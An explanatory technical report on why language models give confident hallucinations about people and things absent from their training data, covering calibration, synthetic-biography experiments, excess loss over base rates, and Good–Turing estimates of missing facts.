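# Confident hallucinations about entities absent from training data, and how to detect them across many queries

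## Seen and unseen entities, confidence and calibration

Large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, answer many factual questions correctly. They also give specific answers that have no basis in anything they learned, which researchers call hallucinations. This section covers cases where a model answers with high confidence about a person or thing absent from its training text, while still answering correctly about those that were present.

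Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. On three attempts it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The model could have replied "I don't know", which researchers call abstention, and the prompt strongly implied that it should if it didn't know the date.

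Newer models have the same failing. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for and got three unrelated wrong expansions, one of them an investment fund (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). Better models recall more facts, but they still have gaps. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall and hallucination, at 68%, according to Artificial Analysis' public model rankings (*All evaluations*).

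An entity is a particular person, place, organisation, work or event that a question can be about. An attribute is the property the question asks for. In the example, the entity is Adam Kalai and the attribute is his birthday. An entity is seen if it appeared in the model's training text and unseen otherwise.

### Probabilities, loss and entropy

Developers first pre-train a model by adjusting its internal numbers step by step until it predicts an enormous body of text well. They then train it further to act as an assistant that follows instructions. An entity is "seen" if it appears in the pre-training text and "unseen" if it doesn't.

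The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a piece of one. The model gives every possible next token a probability, given the tokens so far, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The model therefore assigns a probability to every date after the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", whether or not his date of birth was in its training data. The formula has no separate output for missing knowledge, so "I don't know" is another possible continuation with its own probability.

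Pre-training grades these probabilities by cross-entropy loss, the average over the training texts x of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each:

loss = average of −log p(x)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 if the model gave what came next a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave one half, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. The loss grows steeply as the probability of the true continuation approaches zero, so it is large when a model is nearly certain of a wrong continuation.

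Entropy measures how unpredictable an attribute is for someone who knows only how common each value is. If q(v) is the share of all entities that have the value v, then

entropy = −Σ q(v) log q(v)

These shares are the base rates, the best available guess about an entity when nothing is known about it. If all 365 birthdays are equally common, the entropy is log 365, about 5.90, and a model that knows nothing about individuals cannot achieve a lower average loss. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein et al., 2025) calls this figure the no-knowledge baseline in its experiments on synthetic biographies.

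A model with no information about a person can do worse than the baseline by being confident. Suppose it picks a date, puts 90% on it and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 364 dates. Its loss is about 8.20 when the pick is wrong, which happens 364 times in 365, and about 0.11 when the pick is right. The average is about 8.18, well above the 5.90 it would get by giving every date the same probability.

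### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 90 of every 100 answers it gives at 90% confidence are right. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of answers. One wrong answer at 90% confidence is not by itself evidence of a fault, because a perfectly calibrated model gets about ten of every 100 such answers wrong.

The standard illustration of calibration is a weather forecaster. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) describe one who is calibrated because it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. They add that a forecaster who predicts the yearly average every day is also calibrated, but useless. Similarly, a model asked for someone's birthday could give every date a probability of 1 in 365, whoever the person is. If forced to name a date, the model would be wrong 364 times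 out of 365, but it would still be calibrated because it gave its answer a probability of only 0.27%.

From here on, a confident hallucination means a specific, unsupported answer that a model gives with much more confidence than its chance of being right. A model that puts 90% on an arbitrary date produces confident hallucinations, while one that puts 0.27% on each date does not. A user who sees only the date cannot tell the two models apart.

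Confidence can be measured in several ways, and the results can disagree. One measure is the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Another is how often the same answer comes back when the model is asked the same question many times. A third is the confidence expressed in the reply, whether as a percentage or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts at the birthday question. The replies therefore look like guesses, which suggests that the model did not strongly favour any one date, though three attempts are too few for an estimate. But each reply was a bare date, given after an instruction to answer only from knowledge, so the wording suggests confidence. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses wording alone and treats a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, so all three replies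 would count as confident.

### Four situations behind a question

Einstein's birthday appears many times in ordinary web text, and large models seldom get it wrong, as Kalai and colleagues note. Here the model has seen the entity and learned the fact, so high confidence is appropriate.

A model can also have seen an entity without having learned a particular fact about it, which may have appeared in the training text only once, say in an obituary, or never. Adam Kalai's birthday is probably an example. He is a published researcher, so his name almost certainly occurs in the training text, but his birthday may not. Rarity does not explain every such failure. Kalai and Vempala point out that references to books and articles tend to recur in CVs, institutional pages and indexes, yet models still invent references, perhaps because they lack the capacity to store all the real ones. When Kalai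 and colleagues asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none gave the correct title or year.

Some entities are real but absent from the training data, such as a shopkeeper whom no website mentions or a scientist who first published after the training data ends. Questions about them have true answers that the model had no way to learn. Statisticians measure how much is missing with a quantity called the missing mass, the probability that the next fact drawn from the data source is one the training data did not contain. This includes new facts about seen entities as well as facts about unseen ones.

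An invented entity is a name that researchers make up so that the model should know nothing about it. Responses are easy to grade because no true answer exists. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) create these names by recombining parts of real ones. One of their invented historical events, for example, is the "Battle for Wagner". They count any response other than an abstention as a hallucination. To check that the names are new, they search for each one in a public corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens, using four patterns of capitalisation, and discard any with an exact match.

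That check is good but limited. A name missing from one corpus may appear in another that a company used to train its model, and an exact-match search misses variant spellings. The invented entities also differ a little from rare real ones. Two human raters found them about as plausible but significantly less specific. Jung and Gonen argue that invented concepts can still stand in for rare real ones, but that is an empirical claim about how models behave, and we can't test it by looking at how the names were made.

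These situations are hard to tell apart from the outside. Kim and colleagues offer a partial test in which they rephrase the question without adding hints and vary the instructions and sampling settings. If any variant produces the correct answer, the model had the knowledge but misapplied it, and they call the original error a semantic illusion. If every variant produces a wrong answer and none expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. About ten paraphrases are enough for fairly stable labels. But a confabulation can involve a fact that was absent from the training text or one that was present but poorly learned, so the test does not show whether the model ever saw the entity. The test also requires a correct answer to compare against, so it does not work for invented entities.

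### Three notions of hallucination

The word "hallucination" covers several kinds of failure, so results from different papers are often not comparable. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates three kinds by what the answer is checked against.

One can check a model's answer against the world. A model whose training text ends in September 2023 may name Tokyo when asked for the latest Summer Olympics. That answer has been false since the Paris games of 2024, but it agrees with the training text. Bang and colleagues therefore classify it as a factuality error rather than a hallucination.

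One can check a model's answer against its training data. An answer that nothing in the training text supports is called an extrinsic hallucination. In one illustration, a model asked about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, describes a shop known for its unusual collection of novels.

One can also check the answer against the prompt. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 games in Cape Town, asks where the document says they took place, and gets the reply "Paris", the reply is true but contradicts the source, which makes it an intrinsic hallucination. The intrinsic and extrinsic labels are older than chatbots. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), researchers coined them for tasks with a single input text, where "extrinsic" meant only that a reader could not verify the statement from that text. A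 chatbot often gets no such text, so the training data came to serve as the source.

From here on, "hallucination" without qualification means output that the training data does not support, because that definition fits unseen and invented entities. Awkwardly, this makes some correct answers hallucinations. A model that guesses the birthday of an unseen person will be right about once in 365 tries, and the lucky guess is as unsupported as the others. A model that repeats a falsehood from its training data is wrong without hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues instead define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, but their analysis assumes training data without errors, and in that setting every falsehood is also unsupported.

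The definition is also hard to apply in practice, because outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training text. Researchers get around this by training small models on text they wrote themselves or by asking models about invented names.

None of the three notions includes confidence. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, all but one said hallucination and uncertainty should be distinguished, and four said their own work had done so. A published hallucination rate may therefore mix confident inventions with answers such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1962".

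### One question many times, or many entities once

There are two ways to get multiple answers from a model, and they reveal different things. The DeepSeek-V3 example used one of them, asking the same question repeatedly and comparing the replies. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes the telltale pattern, in which samples of the same factual query give incompatible answers because the model has no stable belief about the answer. But this method can miss confident errors, because a model that assigns 99% probability to a wrong date will repeat it almost every time and appear to know the answer.

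The other way is to ask the same question about many entities. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test that put one question about each of 200 invented microbe names to 57 models. The prompt allowed "NA" for an unknown species. Depending on the model, between 0.5% and 92% of the names received a made-up classification. In this report, a population is a set of questions about different entities, not paraphrases or repeated samples of one question. A population-level measure is a statistic computed over such a set.

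In the microbe test, the researchers knew in advance that every name was fake. Ordinary queries mix known and unknown names. Suppose a model answers 1,000 birthday questions, 700 about people whose dates it learned and 300 about people it never saw, and states 95% confidence in every answer. A random sample of 100 answers would contain about five errors if the model were calibrated, but a sample from this model would contain about 30. That is strong evidence that the other 900 answers contain about 270 errors, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong, because the model gave them all the same confidence.

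Zucchet and colleagues write that overconfident predictions about unseen individuals "can be detected at the population level", which is a claim about many answers taken together. Identifying individual bad answers is a separate task, and a method that succeeds at one task may fail at the other. Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A case can be a single answer or a whole batch, so interpreting an AUROC requires knowing which was used.

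Cross-entropy loss penalizes confident guessing, and a model could avoid this penalty by spreading its probability according to the base rates. Why, then, are models sometimes highly confident about unseen entities? And since a single confident invention can look identical to a correct answer, what can we learn from a batch of answers that we can't learn from one?

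## The synthetic-biography experiment

To study how a model treats people it has never seen, researchers need to know exactly who appears in its training data. Zucchet and colleagues (posted March 2025, revised July 2025) therefore trained small models on biographies of invented people. They mainly studied how models learn facts and why fine-tuning on new people damages what a model already knows, but the set-up also let them track predictions about people missing from the training text.

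### Invented people in varied wording

Zucchet and colleagues adapted a dataset from *Physics of Language Models*, for which Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) generated 100,000 people with unique full names and random attributes. In the adapted version, each person has a unique name and six attributes: a date of birth, two cities, a university, a major and an employer. Each attribute has 25 sentence templates, such as "[name] is a native of [city]", and a biography uses one template per attribute. The name and the type of attribute always come before the value, so the model can only predict the value well if it recalls something about the person.

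The default training set covered 64,000 people. The model was a transformer, the architecture behind most chatbots, with eight layers and 44 million parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary). It trained for 16,000 steps of 128 biographies each, for a total of about two million biographies, or 32 per person. No biography appeared twice.

A model can predict a familiar sentence without having learned the fact in it. To rule this out, Zucchet and colleagues split the 25 templates at random for each person, using 20 for training and keeping five for evaluation. Each person's evaluation templates had appeared in training only in other people's biographies. To answer correctly, the model therefore needed a link between the person's name and the value that held when the wording changed.

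In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on biographies of a similar set of invented people. With one biography per person, the model got the first token of an attribute right 96% of the time on the training texts but only 15% on new wordings of the same facts. With five biographies per person, it scored about 95% on both.

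### What a model could score without knowing anyone

The no-knowledge baseline for these biographies depends on how many values each attribute can take. If the values are equally likely, the entropy is the logarithm of their number, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

| Attribute | Possible values | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 67,200 | 11.12 |
| City (first attribute) | 800 | 6.68 |
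| City (second attribute) | 800 | 6.68 |
| University | 200 | 5.30 |
| Major | 100 | 4.61 |
| Employer | 500 | 6.21 |
| Average | | 6.77 |

The dates cover 200 years of 12 months with 28 days each, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's dataset. The average of about 6.8 nats is the loss from guessing uniformly among about 870 values.

A model with a lower loss on the people it trained on must have learned something about them as individuals.

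### From base rates to individual facts

In every run, the loss on seen people dropped very quickly to the baseline, because the model learned which kinds of value follow which kinds of sentence and how common each value is. After "is a native of", it predicted cities, but it did no better than a model that ignored whose biography it was.

Then the loss stopped falling. How long it stayed flat depended on the number of people, and Zucchet and colleagues fitted the end of this plateau with a simple formula:

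plateau end in steps = 0.43 × (number of people)^0.81

For 64,000 people, this gives a plateau of about 3,400 steps, by the end of which the model has trained on roughly seven biographies of each person. Doubling the number of people makes the plateau about 75% longer.

After the plateau, the model began to link names to values. Its loss on people seen in training fell far below the baseline, and its accuracy climbed. In a separate run with 83,000 people, accuracy ended at 97.7%. The same three stages appeared when the researchers changed the learning rate, batch size, model size or number of people, and even when they replaced attention with a recurrent design.

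One explanation for why learning stalls is that the model needs several biographies of the same person before it has enough statistical evidence that the values belong to that person. The plateau's length grows almost linearly with the number of people, which supports this explanation. Zucchet and colleagues also found that the model develops the mechanism for recall during the plateau, although the loss does not reflect this.

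Earlier research describes the mechanism transformers use to look up facts, often called a recall circuit. Suppose a model has processed "James Frida Zhu is a native of" and is about to predict "Shanghai". Early attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, have gathered the three parts of the name at "Zhu". The middle layers work like a lookup table that maps the name to information about all of the person's attributes. A late attention layer then selects the part that fits "is a native of" and moves it to the position where the model predicts the next word.

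Learning is slow without that last connection. When the model gets a city wrong, training sends a correction backwards through the network along the connections it used. If the model was attending mostly to "is a native of", most of the correction goes to those words instead of the name, where the fact belongs.

To test this account, Zucchet and colleagues trained one model and saved copies of it at several stages. They then trained a new model from scratch, but replaced its attention patterns throughout with those from one of the saved copies. If the plateau is the time the model needs to learn its attention patterns, supplying them should shorten it. Patterns from later copies did make learning faster, and patterns from after the plateau removed the plateau altogether. However, patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage the model attended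 to the words that reveal the type of attribute and gave little attention to the name, which suits learning base rates but not learning about individuals.

Direct measurements fit this picture. Attention from the first token of the value to the name was low early on and rose throughout the plateau. These measurements are only correlational, as the researchers say, and they don't identify every part of the circuit. The replacement experiment is stronger evidence because it tested how changing the attention patterns affected learning.

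The plateau also appeared in the Pythia-160M models, however many biographies each person had. Wang, Shang and colleagues think this happens because template words occur far more often than any name, so the model finishes learning what template words predict when it has barely started on the names. A copy of the model from the plateau gave more similar answers for different people within the same template than a copy from the end of training did.

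### Predictions about people the model never saw

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model throughout training on 16,000 people whose biographies were held out of training. These people's names carry no information about their attributes, so the best prediction is always the base rates, and the loss should ideally reach the baseline and stay there.

Shortly after the plateau, as the loss on seen people began to fall, the loss on held-out people rose above the baseline. The model had stopped predicting the base rates for held-out people and now favoured particular values, nearly always the wrong ones. Its predictions about them had been better calibrated earlier in training, before it had learned facts about any individual.

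Training could not correct this, because the training loss is an average over the training texts and no held-out person appears in them. During the plateau, the model could do no better than predict the base rates for people it had seen, and it did the same for held-out people. Once it could recall individuals, hedging about the people in the training texts only raised its loss, and nothing in those texts rewarded it for continuing to hedge about anyone else.

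The researchers also measured the model's confidence as it predicted attribute values, using the average probability of its most likely token and the average entropy of its predictions. The model was overconfident about held-out people, but less confident than it was about people in its training data, with a lower top probability and higher entropy.

Both measures average over tokens rather than complete answers. Some tokens are easy to predict without knowing anything about the person, such as the word after "Massachusetts Institute of". The average top-token probability therefore doesn't measure the model's confidence in a complete university name or date.

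### Why loss above the baseline describes a group

The rise in loss already says something exact about the held-out people as a group. Let q(v) be the base rate of value v, and let p(v | name) be the probability the model gives to v for a particular name. If names carry no information, an unseen person has value v with probability q(v), whatever the model predicts. The expected loss for that person is then

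−Σ q(v) log p(v | name) = −Σ q(v) log q(v) + Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v | name)]

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the attribute, which is the no-knowledge baseline. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base rates to the model's prediction, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Averaging over many unseen people gives

expected loss − baseline = average KL divergence from the base rates to the prediction

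KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so any departure from the base rates raises the expected loss on unseen people. For seen people, a departure can lower the loss because the model has learned which way to shift its predictions.

Suppose the earlier model, which puts 90% on an arbitrary guess and spreads the rest evenly, is predicting one of 100 equally common majors instead of a birthday. It guesses correctly for one unseen person in 100. Its loss is 0.11 nats for that person and 6.90 for the others, so the average is 6.83, which is 2.22 above the baseline of 4.61.

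The loss of 6.83 is a group average, and no single person has it. One person in 100 has a loss of 0.11, well below the baseline, and looks exactly like someone in the training data. The excess over the baseline is a property of the group, so estimating it requires many people.

Detecting these hallucinations also requires the true answers. The KL divergence for one name can be computed without them, but a high value could mean either knowledge or invention, since a model that puts 99% on the correct major of a person seen in training has also moved far from the base rates. Only a comparison with the true majors can separate the two cases. Zucchet and colleagues had the true answers because they had made up the people.

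Models with the same excess can also distribute their confidence differently. The model in the first example invents answers about everybody with moderate confidence. A second model that gives the base rates for half of the unseen people and puts about 98.9% on a single major for the other half also has an average loss of 6.83 nats, but it invents answers about only half the people, with extreme confidence.

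Loss can far exceed the baseline without the model having a confident answer. Suppose a model spreads almost all of its probability evenly over 50 of the 100 majors and leaves one in a million for the other 50 combined. Its top guess gets just 2%, but its expected loss is about 10.8 nats, because half of the time the true major is one to which it gave almost no probability. Zucchet and colleagues treat loss above the baseline as the sign of overconfidence, and this model is overconfident about which majors are impossible. But a user who asks for a major would get an answer to which the model assigns only 2% probability. The plot of top-token probabilities connects the excess loss to confident answers, so the case for confident hallucination needs both measurements.

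### A difference in averages is not yet a detector

Zucchet and colleagues conclude from the gap in top probability and entropy that hallucinations "can be detected to some extent", but they did not build a detector. They report no AUROC, no error rate at any threshold and no distribution of confidence across individual people, and they call the experiment a preliminary exploration. Their slides for the COLM conference in October 2025 covered how knowledge and hallucinations emerge together, but not detection.

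The missing distributions matter because very different ones can have the same average. For example, a model might give its top answer 95% for every seen person and 70% on average for unseen people. If each unseen person gets exactly 70%, any threshold between the two figures separates the groups perfectly, and the AUROC is 1. But the average is also 70% if 70% of the unseen people get 95% and the rest get about 12%. Confidence then cannot distinguish most unseen people from seen ones, and the AUROC is only 0.65. In both cases, comparing the average confidence for a large group of unseen people with that for a large group of seen people would reveal the difference.

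Some overlap is likely. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) reports that small transformers trained to tell facts from non-facts among random strings gave a visible share of the non-facts the same high confidence as facts. The task is different, but the result illustrates that a model can make some very confident errors even when its average confidence is lower.

The experiment shows that, in this setting, predictions about unseen people are overconfident as a group, but less confident on average than predictions about seen people. Measuring the overconfidence requires true answers. The difference in average confidence can be measured without them, using a group of known people for comparison.

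### Later experiments

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) provide an independent check on the excess loss in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, and they studied how many passes it takes for a stored fact to become readable. They generated up to 100,000 invented people for their main models and kept 5% out of all training. Their score is the baseline minus the loss, in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats), so a negative score means the model did worse than guessing evenly among all values.

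For the people held out of training, the score was negative for every attribute after every pass. The best score on any single attribute was −0.80 bits, which means the loss was 0.55 nats above the baseline. The best average over five attributes was −1.10 bits. Ordinary transformers, which run their layers only once, also scored below zero at every layer, with populations of up to 500,000.

This confirms the direction of the original result better than its size. Massoli and colleagues read predictions from the middle of the network with a small trained adapter, which they fitted only on people the model had seen. The adapter worked almost equally well on other seen people, with a difference of at most 0.017 bits after the final pass, so it had not just memorised the people it was fitted on. But because it was never trained to be uncertain about unknown people, it may make predictions about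 them more confident too. Zucchet and colleagues measured the loss on the model's own output, so their result doesn't have this problem.

Massoli and colleagues also compared the internal states that different names produce in the model. The states for unseen people differed from one another about as much as those for seen people did. States were somewhat similar for seen people who shared an attribute value, but not for unseen people who did. This would be expected if the model processes a new name as a particular individual but has no correct value to attach to it.

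Zucchet and colleagues write that progressively increasing the number of people the model had to remember did not significantly affect their measurements. In the next paragraph, however, they conjecture that the gap in confidence should shrink if the number of names grows while the memory stays the same size, because the names crowd together and new ones become harder to tell from old ones.

The two remarks are compatible if the memory was never crowded. The attributes of 64,000 people amount to about 3.7 million bits, less than a tenth of a bit for each of the model's 44 million parameters, and the model learned 83,000 people almost perfectly. A fair test of the conjecture would keep adding people until the model began to fail on those it had seen, and would compare its confidence on seen and unseen people along the way. The scores of Massoli and colleagues don't settle the conjecture, because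 a fuller memory isn't the only possible reason for the change they show. In their four-pass models, the best average score for unseen people after any pass moved from −9.57 bits with 20,000 people to −1.41 with 100,000. With more people, the facts become readable later, so an early pass can score close to the baseline because the model hasn't retrieved anything yet.

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran the detectors that the original experiment lacked and changed an assumption behind the excess-loss formula. They generated 20,000 people and trained models on 10,000 of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute; otherwise, the attribute was random. They created unseen people for the test by changing the middle names of people in the training set. Then they asked the models for birthplaces and checked whether various detectors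 could tell answers about people in the training set from answers about the altered ones.

Some of the detectors worked well when ρ was 0, as in the original design, but most performed much worse as ρ rose to 0.9. A related test varied the link between the wording of questions and attributes. With no link, perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, had an AUROC close to 1. So confidence can be used to identify individual invented answers, at least in small models with uninformative names, which Zucchet and colleagues had not shown.

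The excess-loss formula needs a correction in this case. When names are informative, the correct prediction for an unseen person is no longer the overall base rate but the rate among people with that surname. The formula becomes

expected loss − baseline = average KL divergence from the surname rates to the prediction − information the surname carries about the value

The last term is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the surname lowers the entropy. With 100 equally common majors and ρ at 0.9, the entropy falls from 4.61 nats to 0.78. For people absent from its training data, a model that learned only the surname rule would put about 90% probability on one major and be right about 90% of the time. Its loss on them would be far below the no-knowledge baseline.

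Wang, Dong and colleagues count such answers as hallucinations because the person is not in the training data, but the model is not overconfident when it gives them. Conversely, the excess-loss test can miss overconfidence. If a model gives 99.9% where the surname rule warrants 90%, its loss can still stay below the overall baseline. Real names carry information about birthplace, language and age, so the baseline for real people has to include everything one could reasonably infer from the name, and nobody has published those rates.

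## What calibration guarantees, and for which queries

The overconfidence in the biography experiment is surprising because larger base models, which have been pre-trained but not trained further, tend to be well calibrated.

Earlier studies found that base models are calibrated about the next token. That is enough for multiple-choice questions, where one letter is the whole answer, but not for open questions, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore measured confidence in meanings. They asked a model each question 50 times, reduced every reply to a short answer and grouped the answers that meant the same thing. The share of replies in the largest group is the semantic confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies mean "Paris", the model's answer is Paris and its semantic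 confidence is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if it is calibrated by this measure.

### Why pre-training produces calibrated answers

Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%. It could lower its loss on these questions by moving some probability from every reply with the most common meaning to the other replies. Moving from 70% to 60% would save about 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pre-training does not leave such easy gains unused.

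An adjustment in their sense multiplies the probability of every reply with the top meaning by a factor that depends only on the semantic confidence, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no such adjustment lowers its loss on that set.

The argument also assumes that pre-training finds any improvement the model can easily learn, which existing theorems only partly support. Whether the adjustment is easy to learn depends on the question. To make "Paris" less likely, the model has to change its probabilities from the first token on, so its internal state must already reflect how its replies would divide among the possible meanings. Given such a state, a small addition to the network is provably enough to make the adjustment. This doesn't depend on the correct answer, because a model can have a good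 estimate of how often it would reply "Paris" without any information about whether Paris is right.

The researchers tested this account in more than 650 evaluations. They used models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. Base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were well calibrated in nearly every case, and models with less than a billion parameters did about as well as large ones. One of the factual sets, SimpleQA, consists of questions that were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. If a model is calibrated on questions it mostly gets wrong, its replies must usually disagree with one another, as they should when it lacks the fact.

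Calibration broke down in two cases where the account does not guarantee it. Base models that reasoned step by step through maths problems could not anticipate their final answers and became underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but many individual attempts reached a different one. Reinforcement learning and training on human preferences, which do not minimise cross-entropy loss, often left models overconfident.

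In a more direct test, the researchers trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 models to produce the model's answer directly from the question. When an add-on closely matched the model's answers, the model tended to be well calibrated. This fits the account, though the comparison covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style on a single set of school maths problems.

The account applies to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because those questions do not resemble the training text. Questions about unseen entities may not resemble it either.

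### Calibration on average and calibration about strangers

A model can be nearly calibrated on a whole set of questions and badly calibrated on a small part of it. Here is an example with made-up figures.

| Questions about | Share of questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen entities | 95% | 97% | 97% | 0 points |
| Unseen entities | 5% | 60% | 1% | 59 points |
| All entities | 100% | 95.15% | 92.2% | 2.95 points |

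The gap for unseen entities is 20 times the gap in the bottom row. An evaluator who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the model is slightly overconfident. A group that makes up 5% of the questions can add at most 5 percentage points to the average gap, however overconfident the model is about it.

In this example, a plot of accuracy against confidence would still show the problem, because every answer at 60% confidence concerns an unseen entity and only 1% of those answers are right. A perfectly calibrated model could not have this gap. But if the model gave every answer 92.2% confidence and its accuracies stayed the same, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 92.2% of all its answers are right. It would still be 91 points overconfident about unseen entities and about 5 points underconfident about seen ones.

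To correct this, the model would have to tell the two groups apart and treat them differently. Nakkiran and colleagues reason more generally that a model will be calibrated on each of two groups separately if it can easily estimate its own distribution of answers and easily identify which group a question belongs to. In their tests, the groups were easy to identify because a maths problem looks nothing like a trivia question. But a question about an unseen person can be identical to one about a seen person except for the name.

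### How often training presents a stranger

The biography model's confidence was lower on average for held-out people than for people it had seen, so reducing confidence further at those lower levels might have reduced its loss on held-out people. The experiment's settings suggest a possible reason why training did not do this, although this is an inference that Zucchet and colleagues did not propose or test.

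Each training step used 128 biographies of people drawn at random from 64,000. The probability that a given person has not appeared by step t is therefore

(1 − 1/64,000)^(128t) ≈ exp(−t/500)

Since every person is equally likely to be drawn, this is also the chance that the next biography is about someone new.

| Training step | Chance that the next biography is about someone new | People not yet met |
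|---|---|---|
| 500 | 37% | about 23,500 |
| 1,000 | 14% | about 8,700 |
| 3,400 (end of plateau) | 0.11% | about 70 |
| 5,000 | 0.005% | about 3 |
| 16,000 (end of training) | practically zero | none |

Training therefore introduced many new people only while the model was still predicting the base rates for everybody. By the time it could recall individuals, almost everyone in the training data had already appeared. The remaining 12,600 steps contained about 1.6 million biographies, and only about 70 of these (one in 23,000) introduced a new person.

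The reward for learning to doubt was correspondingly small. With the figures from the example above, lowering confidence about strangers from 60% to 1% reduces the loss by about 0.86 nats per question about a stranger. Averaged over all questions, the reduction is 0.043 nats if 5% of them concern strangers, but less than 0.00004 nats if one in 23,000 does. In the latter case, even a small drop in confidence about known people can outweigh the gain. If 97% of answers about known people are right, lowering confidence in them from 97% to 96% increases the loss by about 0.0014 nats per question, nearly 40 times the gain.

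In ordinary text, by contrast, some people appear far more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues also trained models on populations of this kind, including one that follows Zipf's law, where the tenth most common person appears a tenth as often as the most common one. With 64,000 people under Zipf's law, about 4% of biographies would still introduce someone new at step 3,400, and about 0.15% at the end of training. The plateau is also shorter when frequencies are unequal, so recall would form while new people were still fairly common. If the argument is right, a model trained on such data should learn to be less confident about unfamiliar names than the default biography model was.

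Progressively increasing the number of people barely changed the measurements of overconfidence, which may count against this argument. If the researchers added people during training, the model stayed overconfident even though training kept introducing new people. If they instead compared separate runs with larger populations, the result is weaker evidence, because the plateau lengthens with the population. Even with 256,000 people, only about 0.6% of biographies would introduce someone new by the time recall formed. A direct test would keep introducing new people at a steady rate after the plateau and check whether confidence about held-out people falls.

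### Estimating how much is missing

For ordinary text, the missing mass measures how often people and facts absent from the training data appear. It can be estimated from the training data, even though that data doesn't contain the missing facts. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of statements.

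Take a corpus with 1,000 statements of people's birthdays:

| Times a birthday appears | People | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 120 | 120 |
| Twice | 140 | 280 |
| Ten times | 60 | 600 |
| Total | 320 | 1,000 |

The estimate is 120/1,000, so there is about a 12% chance that the next birthday statement from the same source concerns a birthday that is not in the corpus. The denominator is the number of statements, not people. More than a third of the people here appear only once, but they account for only 12% of the source's statements.

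This works because predicting a randomly removed statement from the other 999 is almost the same problem as predicting the next statement from all 1,000. The removed statement's fact is absent from the other 999 only if that statement was its sole mention, which happens 12% of the time. The estimate's error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of statements, from about 3 percentage points for 1,000 statements to about 0.1 for a million.

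### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to prove a lower limit on how often a calibrated model makes false statements. They call a fact that appears exactly once in the training data a monofact, and the monofact rate is the Good–Turing estimate. With n training documents, their simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

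The last two terms are small when the training set is large and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. If half of all posts about what somebody had for lunch describe a meal that no other post mentions, about half of a calibrated model's statements about lunches should be false.

Calibration means something different here than in the tests of semantic confidence. The model produces text without being given a question. It is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability appear in real text with that same probability, on average. Miscalibration is the total departure from this ideal.

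The idea behind the proof is that if 12% of real statements are facts missing from the training data, a calibrated model must put roughly 12% of its probability on statements it has not seen. The model can't tell which of those statements are true, and nearly all of them are false, so most of the 12% goes to falsehoods.

The theorem assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the training data contains no errors, and that the documents are independent draws from a source that does not change. It also assumes that there are far more possible falsehoods than facts, and that the training data gives no hint as to which unseen statements are true or how common they are. Versions of the theorem allow moderate departures from this last assumption. Data about someone who eats the same lunch every day would violate it, because a model could learn the pattern and predict tomorrow's meal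 correctly.

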